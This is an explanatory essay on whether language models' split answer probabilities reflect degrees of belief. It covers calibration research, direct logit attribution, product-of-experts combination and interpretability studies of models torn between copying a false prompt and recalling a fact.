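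Many of the post-trained models in the same study were miscalibrated, usually overconfident. When the post-trained Qwen3-8B had to answer competition mathematics questions without reasoning, its calibration error was 0.947, which is only possible if a model is nearly always certain and nearly always wrong.

A comparison of three versions of Mistral-7B suggests that direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the responses people preferred over the ones they rejected, damages calibration. The base model was fairly well calibrated, and so was a version fine-tuned on examples of good responses. That fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining, so the theory still applies. The third version, which had also undergone DPO, was much worse calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues have no reason to expect calibration after DPO or reinforcement learning, though their theory doesn't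 rule it out.

Xiao and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to "preference collapse". If 70% of people prefer one response to another, a model aligned with their preferences tends to favour it much more than 70% of the time. They argue that this tendency carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model settles on one option whether or not it is correct. A bias in the reward may also contribute. According to earlier work summarised in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), the models that score responses during reinforcement learning often favour confident answers regardless of accuracy.

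Chain of thought disrupted calibration even in base models, but it made them underconfident. On GSM8K, the most common answer was almost always right, but well under 100% of responses gave it because separate reasoning attempts reached different answers. This fits the theory, since a model usually can't predict the result of a long calculation before doing it. The share of responses that give the most common answer after reasoning therefore understates how reliable that answer is. The study did not test reasoning on factual questions such as the one about Australia.

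Several groups have since tried to restore calibration. The simplest method is temperature scaling, which sets the temperature to the value that best fits a set of questions with known answers and never changes which answer is most probable. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* that a temperature fitted in one domain often fails in another, which would not happen if post-training had sharpened every distribution by the same amount. They instead fine-tune the model to spread its probability more widely while keeping its answers accurate, and report good calibration, especially in domains outside the training data.

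Xiao and colleagues fine-tune aligned models on questions from the relevant field. When further fine-tuning for accuracy starts to harm calibration, they add a second step in which they group questions by the model's confidence, measure the accuracy in each group and train the model's confidence towards that accuracy. Their methods reduced calibration errors from 14–20% to 2–7%.

Other methods change the reinforcement learning itself. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) rewards the model when its answers are correct and when agreement between its sampled answers tracks correctness, which targets the same quantity that Nakkiran and colleagues measured. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026), building calibration into reinforcement learning improved calibration more than correcting the probabilities afterwards, and doing both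 usually worked best. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) uses the base model to guide the recalibration of its post-trained version.

These repairs make it harder to infer credence from calibration. When a single temperature restores calibration on a dataset, the post-trained model must still have been ranking its answers by reliability to some extent, and only the scale was wrong. The model could still have had credences despite that distortion. But when researchers train a model's confidence towards measured accuracy, the resulting calibration is evidence that the training worked, not that the model had a well-founded degree of belief beforehand. The model might have acquired one during training, much as weather forecasters improve by checking their forecasts against the weather.

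### Groups that cancel out

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.60 to its top answer on each of 1,000 questions about capitals. In 500 of them, the capital is also the best-known city, and the model is right 80% of the time. In the other 500, some other city is better known, and the model is right 40% of the time. That makes 400 + 200 = 600 right answers, so the model is perfectly calibrated on the whole set, but it is underconfident by 20 points on the first half and overconfident by 20 points on the second.

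Conflict between mechanisms could produce this pattern. A mechanism that recalls capitals might work alone in the first half, while a second mechanism that promotes famous cities interferes in the second half. Australia is in the second half, so the 0.60 on Canberra would come from a group where such answers are right only 40% of the time. This conflict would not show up in the overall calibration, which would still be good.

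If the network could tell the halves apart, training would push it to give them different probabilities. With two candidate answers per question, giving the top answer 0.60 throughout yields an average loss of 0.673. Changing this to 0.80 in the first half and 0.40 in the second would reduce the loss to 0.587. The other answer would then rank first in the second half, so the model would be right more often there, but it would switch from Canberra to Sydney. Nakkiran and colleagues extend their theory to such cases, and expect a model to be calibrated on several kinds of question at once if it can easily identify the kind. Hidden miscalibration should therefore survive mainly where the groups are hard to recognise, or too rare in the training text for separating them to reduce the loss much.

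Such groups do occur in real models. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, examined 12 base models on three datasets of multiple-choice questions and one dataset about which of two responses a person had preferred. To find groups without defining them in advance, they trained a small network on the model's final internal state for each question, so that it placed questions with similar errors close together. They then averaged the errors of nearby questions to find where the model was overconfident or underconfident, and checked the result on questions held back from training.

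In 18 of the 48 combinations of model and dataset, the worse of the two groups had a calibration error at least 0.06 higher than that of the whole dataset. In those 18 cases, the worse group contained an average of 41% of the test questions. For Llama-3.2-3B on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, the difference was 0.124. Many other combinations showed almost no difference.

A search for badly calibrated groups will find some by chance. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore repeated the whole procedure with shuffled labels, 20 times for each of six combinations. For Llama-3.2-3B, the shuffled data produced an average excess of 0.025, and the real excess was clearly larger in all six combinations. Runs with different random starting points also found largely the same groups.

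We can't tell from these results whether competing mechanisms are responsible. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar do not claim to explain the groups, and in the one case they inspected, the groups did not simply follow the subject of the questions. The differences grew with model size in several model families, which they suggest may be because larger models improve faster in some areas than in others. Uneven knowledge could therefore produce hidden groups without any conflict between mechanisms. A more direct test would sort questions by whether the suspected mechanism is active, for example by comparing calibration on countries whose best-known city is the capital with calibration on countries like Australia.

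The model's internal state contained enough information to find the groups, but the output probabilities evidently did not fully reflect it. This doesn't refute the theory of Nakkiran and colleagues, because the small network learned from thousands of labelled exam questions, and the same distinction may have been of little use in pretraining. The prompts for the exam questions also contained no solved examples, so they may have been less familiar to the models.

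Nakkiran and colleagues also say that they would not be surprised by miscalibration on TruthfulQA, a dataset of questions that people often get wrong, because the dataset isn't typical of the training text. The belief that Sydney is Australia's capital is a common misconception of this kind, so their theory gives less reason to expect calibration on the running example than on an ordinary trivia question.

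Miscalibration within hidden groups of questions doesn't rule out credences, because people are miscalibrated in this way too. Someone may be well calibrated on a general quiz but overconfident about geography and underconfident about history, and still have a degree of belief about Canberra. No one could be calibrated in every possible group, since a group can consist of a single question, on which the answer is either right or wrong. A good credence requires calibration in the groups that the believer has the information to tell apart. Some of the base models fell short of that standard, as most people would.

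### Calibration by imitation

*Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) raises a different objection, that a model could be calibrated by imitating a calibrated person. If its training text contained many statements by a forecaster who is right 60% of the time when claiming to be 60% sure, the model could copy those figures. The copied figures would be calibrated, but they would express the forecaster's confidence and would not depend on what the model knows.

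The objection is strongest for probabilities that a model states in words about questions people have already discussed. It explains the results for base models less well. Imitated confidence would match the accuracy of the person imitated. Suppose that person is right on 60% of a set of questions, while a small model gets 20% right and a large one 80%. The same borrowed confidence can't be calibrated for both models. Yet Nakkiran and colleagues found that small and large base models were about equally well calibrated on the same datasets although they differed in accuracy, so each model's confidence was close to its own accuracy.

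A model could also imitate the mixture of right and wrong answers that people write, although it would then look underconfident wherever most writers are right. The five solved examples in each prompt make this explanation less likely. In text that begins with correct answers to quiz questions, the next answer is nearly always correct too, so predicting it is almost the same task as working out the fact, and any remaining uncertainty is mostly about the fact. A base model that sees only "What is the capital of Australia?" has no solved examples to go on, so its probability of 0.60 could reflect what people tend to write.

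Pretraining rewards calibration, but this explains only why a model became calibrated. It does not show, as a sceptic may claim, that there is no need to mention belief. Something in the network must still vary with the model's chance of being right, giving 0.60 on some questions and 0.95 on others. Sensitivity to one's own reliability is also part of what a credence is. If a person's confidence bore no relation to how often they were right, we would doubt that it measured their degree of belief. Their sensitivity would count however they acquired it, whether through schooling or natural selection.

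Still, sensitivity to reliability isn't enough to make something a credence. A table listing how often each of a thousand quiz answers has proved correct would be sensitive to reliability, but nobody would say that the table believes anything. Its entries don't play the role that beliefs play in reasoning and choice. The balance between two mechanisms could be calibrated in the same limited way if the strength of each tracked how often it is right.

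## How do opposing contributions add up to one distribution?

A transformer produces a split answer by adding up contributions from its components. Attention heads and MLPs only add to the residual stream, so researchers can divide the log-odds of Canberra against Sydney into a contribution from each component. This technique is called direct logit attribution, and much of the evidence for competing mechanisms relies on it.

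### From component outputs to log-odds

Suppose the prompt is "The capital of Australia is" and each city's name is a single token, so that one pass through the network settles the answer. Let *o*_c be the vector that component *c* adds to the residual stream, counting the initial embedding as a component. After the last layer, the stream is the sum *h* = Σ *o*_c. The network then normalises *h*, dividing it by its own size ρ (the root mean square of its entries) and multiplying each entry by a learned constant. These constants form the vector *s*. The matrix that produces the logits, called the unembedding matrix, holds one vector *u*ₜ for each token, and the token's logit is the dot product

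$$z_t = \frac{u_t \cdot (s \odot h)}{\rho}$$

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. Softmax divides every exponential by the same total, which cancels when we take the ratio of two answers' probabilities. At temperature 1, this leaves

$$\log\frac{p_{\text{Canberra}}}{p_{\text{Sydney}}} = z_{\text{Canberra}} - z_{\text{Sydney}} = \sum_c \frac{w \cdot o_c}{\rho}, \qquad w = s \odot (u_{\text{Canberra}} - u_{\text{Sydney}})$$

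Each term in the sum is one component's contribution, positive if it raises the odds of Canberra over Sydney and negative if it lowers them. A contribution of one nat multiplies those odds by about 2.7. Some models also subtract the mean of *h* or add a fixed bias, but the contributions still add up.

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) presents this rearrangement as the basis for measuring each component's direct contribution to a prediction. In their study of contradictory memories, Pham and colleagues report an error of at most 0.0001 between the summed contributions and the actual logits.

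*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* applies the same accounting to prompts in which Qwen3-4B labels a sentence after seeing twelve labelled examples. The correct label led by 0.68 nats on average, which would give a split of about 66–34 with no other candidates. Attention in the last six layers added 0.66 nats to this lead and attention in the nine layers before them added 0.14, while the late MLPs subtracted 0.11.

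Only differences between logits affect the probabilities. A component that adds 2 to both cities' logits leaves the odds between them unchanged, though it makes both more likely and every other token less likely. Lowering Sydney's logit by 2 changes those odds as much as raising Canberra's by 2, so the odds alone don't show which happened in an experiment. Ortu and colleagues found that the heads helping the true answer mostly worked by lowering the false one's logit.

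### Two routes to 60%

Logit attribution makes the difference between conflict and weak evidence concrete. In the conflict case, one component adds 2.4 to Canberra's logit and another adds 2.0 to Sydney's. In the weak-evidence case, the contributions are 0.4 to Canberra and 0 to Sydney. The log-odds are 0.4 both times, and with only two candidates the probability of Canberra is

$$\frac{e^{0.4}}{e^{0.4} + 1} \approx 0.60$$

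Removing a push shows the difference.

| | Push for Canberra | Push for Sydney | Canberra | Canberra without the Sydney push | Canberra without the Canberra push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 2.4 | 2.0 | 60% | 92% | 12% |
| Weak evidence | 0.4 | 0 | 60% | 60% | 50% |

The output probabilities for this prompt are the same in each case, so no amount of sampling could distinguish the cases. Looking inside the model could, if removing a component subtracted only that component's contribution. In real networks, removal usually changes other things too.

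### What removing a component changes

The size ρ depends on everything in the residual stream, including the component being removed. If removing the Sydney push made the stream 10% smaller, the remaining logit gap of 2.4 would grow to about 2.67, and Canberra's probability would rise to 94% instead of 92%. The final normalisation scales every difference between logits by the same factor, much like a temperature. It therefore can't by itself make Sydney overtake Canberra.

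Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured how much this matters in GPT-2 Small. For each attention head, they compared the logit attribution, which keeps the original ρ, with the change in the correct token's logit when they subtracted the head's output and recalculated ρ. On average, the two differed by 49% of the true effect. When they retrained the model to use a fixed scale, the difference disappeared. The error should often be smaller for the gap between two nearly tied answers' logits, because rescaling a small gap changes it only a little.

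The rescaling can reverse the apparent effect of a head. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports that zeroing the output of one head in Pythia-160M could increase the correct answer's lead, even though the head contributed positively to that lead. The head was in the last attention layer, and no later component in this model could respond to the change, so normalisation was the only possible cause. For example, if a head supplies 0.1 of a lead of 2.0 and removing it shrinks the stream by 10%, normalisation scales the remaining 1.9 up to 2.11.

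Removing a component earlier in the network also changes the input to later ones. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz et al., 2023) showed that when one attention layer was disabled, another compensated. It also found that late MLP layers tend to lower the logit of the model's top answer.

More recent work suggests that the compensating components do nothing special when another is removed. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, asked four instruction-tuned models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the verdict. The researchers varied the signal in these core neurons gradually instead of deleting it, and measured how much each later component *r* then contributed to the correct verdict. Over the range of naturally occurring values, most contributions followed a straight line:

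$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

λ is 1 in the unmodified model, 0 when the core signal doesn't distinguish true from false, and −1 when it takes the value for the opposite verdict. Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later directions and found that 68 had a slope *γ*ᵣ reliably different from zero. The slope was negative in 52 of these, meaning that the direction opposed the core signal, even in the unmodified model. They call these directions counterweights. Deleting the core signal also removes the counterweights' opposition to it, so the model appears to repair the damage.

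Suppose the pushes in the conflict case were 2.4 for Canberra and 2.5 for Sydney, and a counterweight added 0.5 toward Canberra in response to the Sydney push. The total would still be 0.4. Judging by the direct contributions, removing the Sydney push should leave 2.4 + 0.5 = 2.9, or 95% for Canberra. But the counterweight would disappear too, so the actual result would be 2.4, or 92%. With a dozen counterweights, the difference could be much larger.

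Logit attribution also credits the component that writes to the logits, even though another component may have supplied the information. In Qwen3-4B, the heads that find the matching label in the examples write little of the answer directly, and later heads and MLPs pass on much of the information these heads collect. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* reports that the attention layers containing these heads supplied only 0.14 nats directly, but knocking out twenty of the heads lowered the correct label's lead by 0.74 nats on a different set of prompts.

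### Opposing pushes are ordinary

Large contributions in opposite directions may have nothing to do with competition between answers. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, studied a four-layer model in which six heads in the third layer removed about 90% of what one head in the first layer had written, apparently to free space in the residual stream. Logit attribution still assigned the first-layer head and the third-layer heads large, opposing contributions.

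In one example, the model had to continue a sentence about something being in a cupboard, "either on the top or on the". The first-layer head seemed to favour "bottom" over "top". But when Janiak and colleagues replaced that head's input with unrelated text, its apparent support for "bottom" hardly changed, so the head could not have been using the sentence to choose the word.

Large opposing contributions seem to be normal. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, added up the contributions of individual MLP units and attention channels for and against the predicted token in 18 models. The median total against it was seven times the net contribution. Yet in a model the size of GPT-2 small, 53 components accounted for 90% of the net, and eight could produce the prediction with every other unit and channel at that position set to zero. Oskin concludes that the opposing contributions mostly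 come from maintaining the residual stream and are not a rival circuit.

Those figures compare the predicted token with the average token, not with a particular rival, so they don't rule out a contest between Canberra and Sydney. But they do mean that finding a large push against Canberra isn't enough to establish one. Someone would also have to show that the push favours Sydney in particular and depends on the question.

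### Several partial mechanisms for one fact

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, used logit attribution to study how an older model, Pythia-2.8b, recalls facts. Their 106 prompts covered ten kinds of fact, including capital cities, and took forms such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". They found four types of component that contribute to the answer:

- Subject heads attend to the subject and raise facts about it, such as "Italy" and "Rome" for the Colosseum. They do this even when the facts are irrelevant. One kept raising "basketball" when the prompt asked for Michael Jordan's country.
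- Relation heads attend to the words that say what kind of answer is needed. For the Colosseum prompt, they raise many countries and don't particularly favour the right one.
- Mixed heads do both jobs. Some ranked the correct answer first on their own, while others ranked it well below related words.
- MLPs raise many answers of the right kind, again without favouring the correct one.

Most of these contributions were not enough on their own. Subject heads did not identify the requested fact, and relation heads and MLPs did not identify the subject. Only the correct answer gained from all of them. Subject heads supplied 18% of its logit, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLPs 30%. In calculating these shares, Chughtai and colleagues left out several components that suppressed the answer.

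They also removed each type's direct effect on the logits but left its influence on later components in place, so that those components would not compensate and hide the result. On capital cities, the average loss was 1.41 before any removal. It rose by 67% without the subject heads, 91% without the mixed heads, 206% without the relation heads and 223% without the MLPs. These losses imply that removing the relation heads' direct effect lowered the typical probability of the right city from about 24% to about 1%.

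Their toy example is a network that decides whether a number is divisible by 6. One circuit adds 1 to "true" for even numbers and another adds 1 for multiples of 3, while a constant of 1.5 favours "false". The number 12 gets 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so the network answers "true", whereas 4 gets 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so it answers "false". The constant sets how much support "true" needs and does not represent a judgement that 12 is indivisible by 6.

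The Canberra–Sydney split could also arise through additive recall. Subject heads might raise both cities because both are associated with Australia. Chughtai and colleagues found that one of the relation heads they examined on capital-city prompts raised cities in general, including Mumbai and Chicago, so a similar head might also raise both. If the subject heads gave Canberra 1.5 and Sydney 1.6, and everything else gave Canberra 2.0 and Sydney 1.5, the log-odds would be −0.1 + 0.5 = 0.4. The split would again be 60–40, but with no component devoted to Sydney.

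The four types may not describe newer models well. The boundaries between head types were partly arbitrary, and the dataset contained only prompts where the right answer was among the model's top ten. In the larger Pythia-6.9B, relation heads often did favour the correct answer, because earlier heads had already copied information about the subject to the words the relation heads attend to.

### Adding logits is not averaging opinions

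A mixture of mechanisms is a weighted average of their probability distributions. It describes a system that picks one mechanism at random and then answers from that mechanism alone. A model that gives Canberra a probability of 60% and Sydney 40% doesn't necessarily work this way, and the split doesn't mean that 60% of the model has settled on Canberra and 40% on Sydney.

Adding logits multiplies distributions instead. If two components contribute *a*ₜ and *b*ₜ to the logit of token *t*, then

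$$p_t \propto e^{a_t + b_t} = e^{a_t} \times e^{b_t}$$

If we rescale each factor on the right to sum to 1, we get the probability distribution that one component would give alone. The output is therefore proportional to the product of the two components' distributions. Machine learning researchers call this a product of experts. Hinton's *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence* describes it as multiplying several models' probability distributions together and then renormalising.

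The two rules can disagree sharply about an answer that neither expert prefers:

| | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Expert 2 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Average | 0.455 | 0.455 | 0.09 |
| Normalised product | 0.345 | 0.345 | 0.31 |

Before rescaling, Canberra and Sydney each get 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.009, and Melbourne gets 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.0081. Dividing by the total of 0.0261 gives Melbourne about 0.31. Melbourne's share rises from 0.09 because each expert assigns only 0.01 to the other's top answer. Two confident mechanisms in conflict can therefore produce an answer that has a low probability under either one alone.

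When two experts favor the same answer, multiplying their probabilities favors it more strongly than averaging them does. If each gives Canberra 0.70 and Sydney 0.30, the average for Canberra is 0.70, but the normalized product is about 0.84. An expert with no preference moves the average closer to an even split but doesn't change the normalized product, just as a component that adds 0 to every logit doesn't change the output.

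With pushes of 2.4 toward Canberra and 2.0 toward Sydney, the Canberra component alone would give Canberra 92%, and the Sydney component alone would give it 12%. The equally weighted average is 52%, but the network produces 60% because it adds the pushes before converting them to a probability. "Mixture of committed mechanisms" is therefore an inexact description of contributions added within one pass. "A sum of pushes" would be more accurate for the conflict reading, and the 60% does not measure the share of the model that supports Canberra.

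The final distribution can still match a mixture that exists elsewhere, such as the mix of answers that writers give, if the network learns logits with the right difference. A genuine mixture also arises when a model reasons in writing before it answers. If each piece of reasoning leads to one city, the probability of a final answer is the average over all the reasoning the model might have written.

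### Evidence also adds up

Opposing pushes might seem to show that the model has no degree of belief, only a tug-of-war. But Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising a credence in light of evidence, has the same additive form. For pieces of evidence *E*₁, *E*₂ and so on that are independent once we know which city is the capital,

$$\log\frac{P(\text{Canberra} \mid E)}{P(\text{Sydney} \mid E)} = \log\frac{P(\text{Canberra})}{P(\text{Sydney})} + \sum_i \log\frac{P(E_i \mid \text{Canberra})}{P(E_i \mid \text{Sydney})}$$

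The first term is the log-odds before the evidence, and each piece of evidence adds a term. For example, someone who starts with no preference between Canberra and Sydney might vaguely remember reading about a parliament in Canberra. They think they would be 11 times as likely to have this memory if Canberra is the capital than if Sydney is, which adds log 11, or about 2.4. They also know that Sydney is the bigger and more famous city. Since the capital is the best-known city in most countries, they treat this as 7.4 times as likely if Sydney is the capital, which subtracts 2.0. The total is 0.4, which gives a credence of 0.60 in Canberra. Someone else whose only evidence is a faint hint that adds 0.4 ends up with the same credence.

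The first person corresponds to the conflict case and the second to the weak-evidence case. The first would move to 92% on learning that a city's fame was irrelevant here, and the second would stay at 60%. We would still say that the first person has a degree of belief, even though the considerations support different answers. Opposing contributions alone therefore do not count against the credence reading or the combined reading.

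An opposing push can also correct for a known bias. In Qwen3-4B, 24 heads push against the most recent label in the context. Ablating them raised the correct label's average lead by 1.39 nats, but *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* reports that the model then favoured the most recent label because of its position. An ablation that makes a model more confident in the right answer may therefore remove something useful.

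Adding the contributions doesn't by itself make the total a reasonable credence, though. Philosophers have studied the same problem in combining several people's opinions. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, argue that averaging probabilities can be justified as a fair procedure but not as a way of forming an accurate judgement. Multiplying probabilities can be justified on grounds of accuracy, and so can geometric pooling, which means averaging log-odds when there are two answers. The choice between multiplying and geometric pooling depends on whether the people's information is shared or private.

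The same distinction applies to components. If two components each add 1.0 to Canberra's score based on separate evidence, the total is 2.0 and 88% is the right probability. If both rely on the same weakly memorized sentence, that evidence justifies only 1.0, or 73%, and adding their contributions counts it twice. Training could prevent this by making both contributions smaller.

The size of a push should also match the strength of the evidence. Sydney's fame is a reasonable clue for a model that has barely learned which city is the capital, but reliable recall of Canberra should outweigh it many times over. If the prompt stated that Australia's capital is not its best-known city, fame would no longer support Sydney, and a push that stayed at 2.0 would not be functioning as evidence.

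## What happens inside when two mechanisms favour different answers?

Researchers have studied opposing mechanisms most closely with prompts that contradict what a model learned in training. If a prompt states that Sydney is the capital of Australia and then asks for the capital, copying from the prompt favours Sydney and recall from training favours Canberra. Because the experimenters know in advance which answer each mechanism favours, they can look for the components that promote each one.

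### Early experiments on small models

*Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* used 62,992 prompts that named a false capital, such as London for Poland. The researchers took one of the 384 attention heads in Pythia-1.4b, which favoured the true capital, and multiplied its output by −0.7. The model then switched to the false capital on 86 of 100 prompts where it had previously given the true one. On the full set, the share of answers naming the false capital rose from 26% to 86.2%, and the share naming the true one fell from 43% to 4%.

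Because the factor was negative, the intervention made the head work against the answers it normally supports, at 70% of its usual strength. This proves that the head can change the outcome, but not that it normally decides it. Moving the model towards true answers was much harder, and strengthening the same head only raised their share from 43% to 50%. The head also seems to deal with geography rather than truth in general. It promotes place names and related words, and when the researchers applied the same factor to facts from many fields, the model gave fewer true answers and fewer false ones.

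One of their results looks more like a degree of belief. The more often a country appeared in the training text, the more often the model gave its true capital despite the prompt, much as people are harder to talk out of facts they have met many times. This pattern vanished when the researchers reversed the head, so the head may pass on how strong the memory is. But only 4% of the answers were still true after the reversal, so any remaining pattern would have been hard to detect.

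The iPhone experiment by Ortu and colleagues used the prompt "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small followed the false statement 96% of the time. The copied answer began to pull ahead after the fifth of the model's 12 layers, and attention blocks contributed more to its lead than MLPs did. Several attention heads promoted "Google", while two others made up about 70% of the heads' total contribution against it. Ortu and colleagues then multiplied the attention that these two heads paid to the word "Google" by five, changing two numbers out of 33,264. This raised the share of prompts on which the true answer won from 4% to 50%. In Pythia-6.9B, the same change to three heads raised that share from 30% to 50%.

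### Lowering one answer without raising the other

Those two heads attended mainly to the word "Google" and favoured "Apple" by lowering the logit of "Google", by 1.13 and 1.05 on average. They contributed less to the logit of "Apple" than the average head in their layers did. Earlier research had found that the same two heads suppress copying in GPT-2 small. Ortu and colleagues suspect that it is easier for a head to learn to lower the logit of a word in the prompt than to raise the logit of the correct word.

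A head that only lowers Sydney's logit needs no information about which city is the capital. Suppose a prompt has falsely named Sydney as the capital, and the logits are 3 for Sydney, 1 for Canberra and 0 for Melbourne. The table shows the effect of a suppressing head that lowers Sydney's logit by 2.4.

| | Sydney | Canberra | Melbourne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before suppression | 84% | 11% | 4% |
| After suppression | 33% | 49% | 18% |

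Canberra becomes the most likely answer, but it remains about 2.7 times as likely as Melbourne. If the model had wrongly recalled Melbourne as the capital, the same head would have made Melbourne the most likely answer.

A replication by other researchers, *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, supports this account. One of its tests replaced the repeated sentence with a question, such as "What company developed iPhone?" Without any intervention, GPT-2 small gave the true answer to 2,158 questions and the false one to 2,171. Boosting the two suppressing heads cut the false answers to 175. But true answers rose by only about 600, while about 1,400 questions now got an answer that was neither, because the heads made the copied word less likely and the next most likely word took its place.

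In GPT-2 small, the copying heads behave as the conflict reading expects, but most of the opposing effect from attention heads comes from suppressing copying. A supporter of the combined reading could see this suppression as a sensible discount on an unreliable source, but it would then have to be stronger for unreliable statements than for reliable ones. Every statement that Ortu and colleagues put after "Redefine" was false, so their results can't show whether the heads would suppress a true answer just as much.

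### Replications and larger models

The replication confirmed that heads in GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B favour the true answer by suppressing the copied one. It also found problems with the prompts. Even without the false statement, GPT-2 small ranked the true answer first on only 5,179 of the 10,000. But removing the unsuitable prompts made little difference to the main result. The true answer still won about 5% of the time before the intervention and 46% after it.

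A more serious problem was that over half of the original prompts concerned vehicles or electronics, and most of these products' names began with the maker's name, like "Honda Aviator", so the model could copy either answer from the prompt. In most other subject areas, the model still usually favoured the false answer after the intervention. Some of the apparent competition between memory and copying may therefore have been between two words the model could copy.

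Llama 3.1 8B was much harder to steer. In logit attribution, one head strongly favoured the copied answer, while support for the true answer was spread over several heads. About half of each answer's final logit appeared only in the last layer, and the researchers couldn't explain why. Their method may have missed the heads that matter.

In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) provide evidence that the method matters. They rescaled each head in turn and kept only those for which this shifted the answer in the same direction across several kinds of prompt. They chose the heads using only questions about capitals, then tested them on six kinds of fact. With a false sentence in the prompt, Llama 3 8B, a close relative of the other model, gave the true answer 11.0% of the time. Rescaling the chosen heads raised this to 77.4%. When a whole paragraph supported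 the false answer, rescaling raised the share of true answers from 0.4% to 73.7%. The prompts and interventions differed from those in the replication, so the comparison is rough. Still, the model evidently retained facts that it almost never gave as answers, so a very low output probability under a misleading prompt doesn't mean that the fact is gone.

However, individual heads did not have fixed roles. Li, Chen and Tong identified the four heads in Gemma-2b whose removal most changed the false capital's probability when the prompt contained one false sentence. When the prompt contained a persuasive false paragraph instead, removing two of these heads had the opposite effect. Removing one of the two raised the false capital's probability by 0.13 with the sentence but lowered it by 0.17 with the paragraph. The effects of interventions also didn't add up when combined. With a false paragraph,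 the best single intervention raised the true answer's probability from 0.03 to 0.12 and the best three together raised it to 0.24, but the best ten together raised it only to 0.14.

A small theoretical model explains how one head can serve both sources. It has two layers with one head each, and it must solve two tasks: recalling a fact about a subject, and repeating the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. In the solution that Li, Chen and Tong construct, the second head does both. Its attention to the word to be copied is proportional to *e*^C₁ and its attention to the subject is proportional to *e*^C₂. It writes the copied word with strength *C*₃ and the remembered fact with strength *C*₄. If a prompt calls for both tasks at once, the model gives the remembered answer when

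$$e^{C_1} C_3 < e^{C_2} C_4$$

and the copied one otherwise. If the two attention terms are 3 and 2 and the strengths are 1 and 2, for example, recall wins by 4 to 3. A head has a fixed amount of attention to divide, so attending more to one source means attending less to the other. Li, Chen and Tong prove that ordinary training can produce such a head in a simplified version of this model. Nobody could remove the copying while keeping the recall by deleting that head.

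### One mechanism can weaken another

One mechanism may also weaken another before either affects the logits. Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, found this in models that process text and images. They gave the models a false written statement, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Tokyo, then asked about the same subject by name or with a picture. They kept only cases where the model could identify the subject and recall the fact when no false statement was present.

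When asked which country a building was in, Gemma-3-12B gave the remembered answer 2% of the time if the question named the building and 83% of the time if it showed a picture. This was the largest difference found. The difference was small for many other combinations of model and question, and in the larger Gemma-3-27B, pictures hardly ever led to more remembered answers.

To find the cause, they stopped the part of the network processing the name from attending to the false statement. This shifted the log-odds strongly towards the remembered answer. When they repeated the test with the MLP outputs at that position fixed at their values from the ordinary run, most of the shift disappeared. Attention to the false statement must therefore have been weakening the MLPs that normally recall the fact. A picture takes more layers to recognise, and Paraselli and colleagues argue that the suppression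 of recall then comes too late. When they took the picture's representation from a late layer and fed it into the first layer, the models followed the false statement much more often.

For a named building, attention to the prompt has already weakened recall, so the result is not the sum of copying and recall at full strength. This is also some of the better evidence for the conflict reading. The models received the same false statement about the same building in both versions, and they could recognise the building in the picture. A difference in processing time is no reason to change one's degree of belief about where the Eiffel Tower is. A defender of the credence reading might reply that the models are less sure that the statement and the picture concern the same building. That could explain a modest difference, but hardly one of 81 points, since the models had already passed the recognition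 test.

### Prompts won and probabilities

Most figures from these experiments count how often each answer won, so a win rate of 96% doesn't mean that the copied answer had a probability of 0.96. If the model gave the copied answer 0.55 and the true answer 0.45 on each of 100 prompts, the copied answer would win on all 100. If the true answer wins on half the prompts after an intervention, the model could be almost certain on each prompt or close to 50–50 on all of them. The answers would be split in the sense of the Canberra example only in the second case.

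Win rates are also a poor measure of the size of a push. Suppose the copied answer's lead in log-odds follows a bell curve across prompts. If the standard deviation is 1 nat, a win rate of 96% implies an average lead of about 1.75 nats, and an intervention has to remove all of it to bring the rate down to 50%. If the standard deviation is only 0.2 nats, removing 0.35 nats would be enough. The other answer's jump from 4% to 50% could therefore come from a large push, or from a small one on prompts where the two answers were already close.

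*When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports the probabilities two models gave for the next word of "The wolf is howling at the". With text alone, LLaVA-NeXT gave "moon" 78%. With a picture of a wolf howling at the sun, it gave "sun" 26% and "moon" 17%, roughly a 60–40 split between the two, and the rest went to other words. Gemma3 gave "sun" 44% and "moon" 0.02% with the same picture, so a prompt that splits one model's answer may not split another's.

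Across 436 such pictures, attention blocks in LLaVA-NeXT tended to favour the answer that matched the picture, while MLPs tended to favour the usual answer. The 20 heads that most favoured the picture's answer devoted about 60% of their attention to the image, compared with 28% for the 20 that most favoured the usual answer. This is close to what the conflict reading describes, with a divided output and identifiable components favouring each answer. But these averages do not establish what produced the split over the wolf. The researchers also chose the pictures to contradict common sense and kept only examples where the model favoured the usual answer without the picture, so the results do not show how often such a conflict underlies an ordinary split answer.

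### Is the split about what is true?

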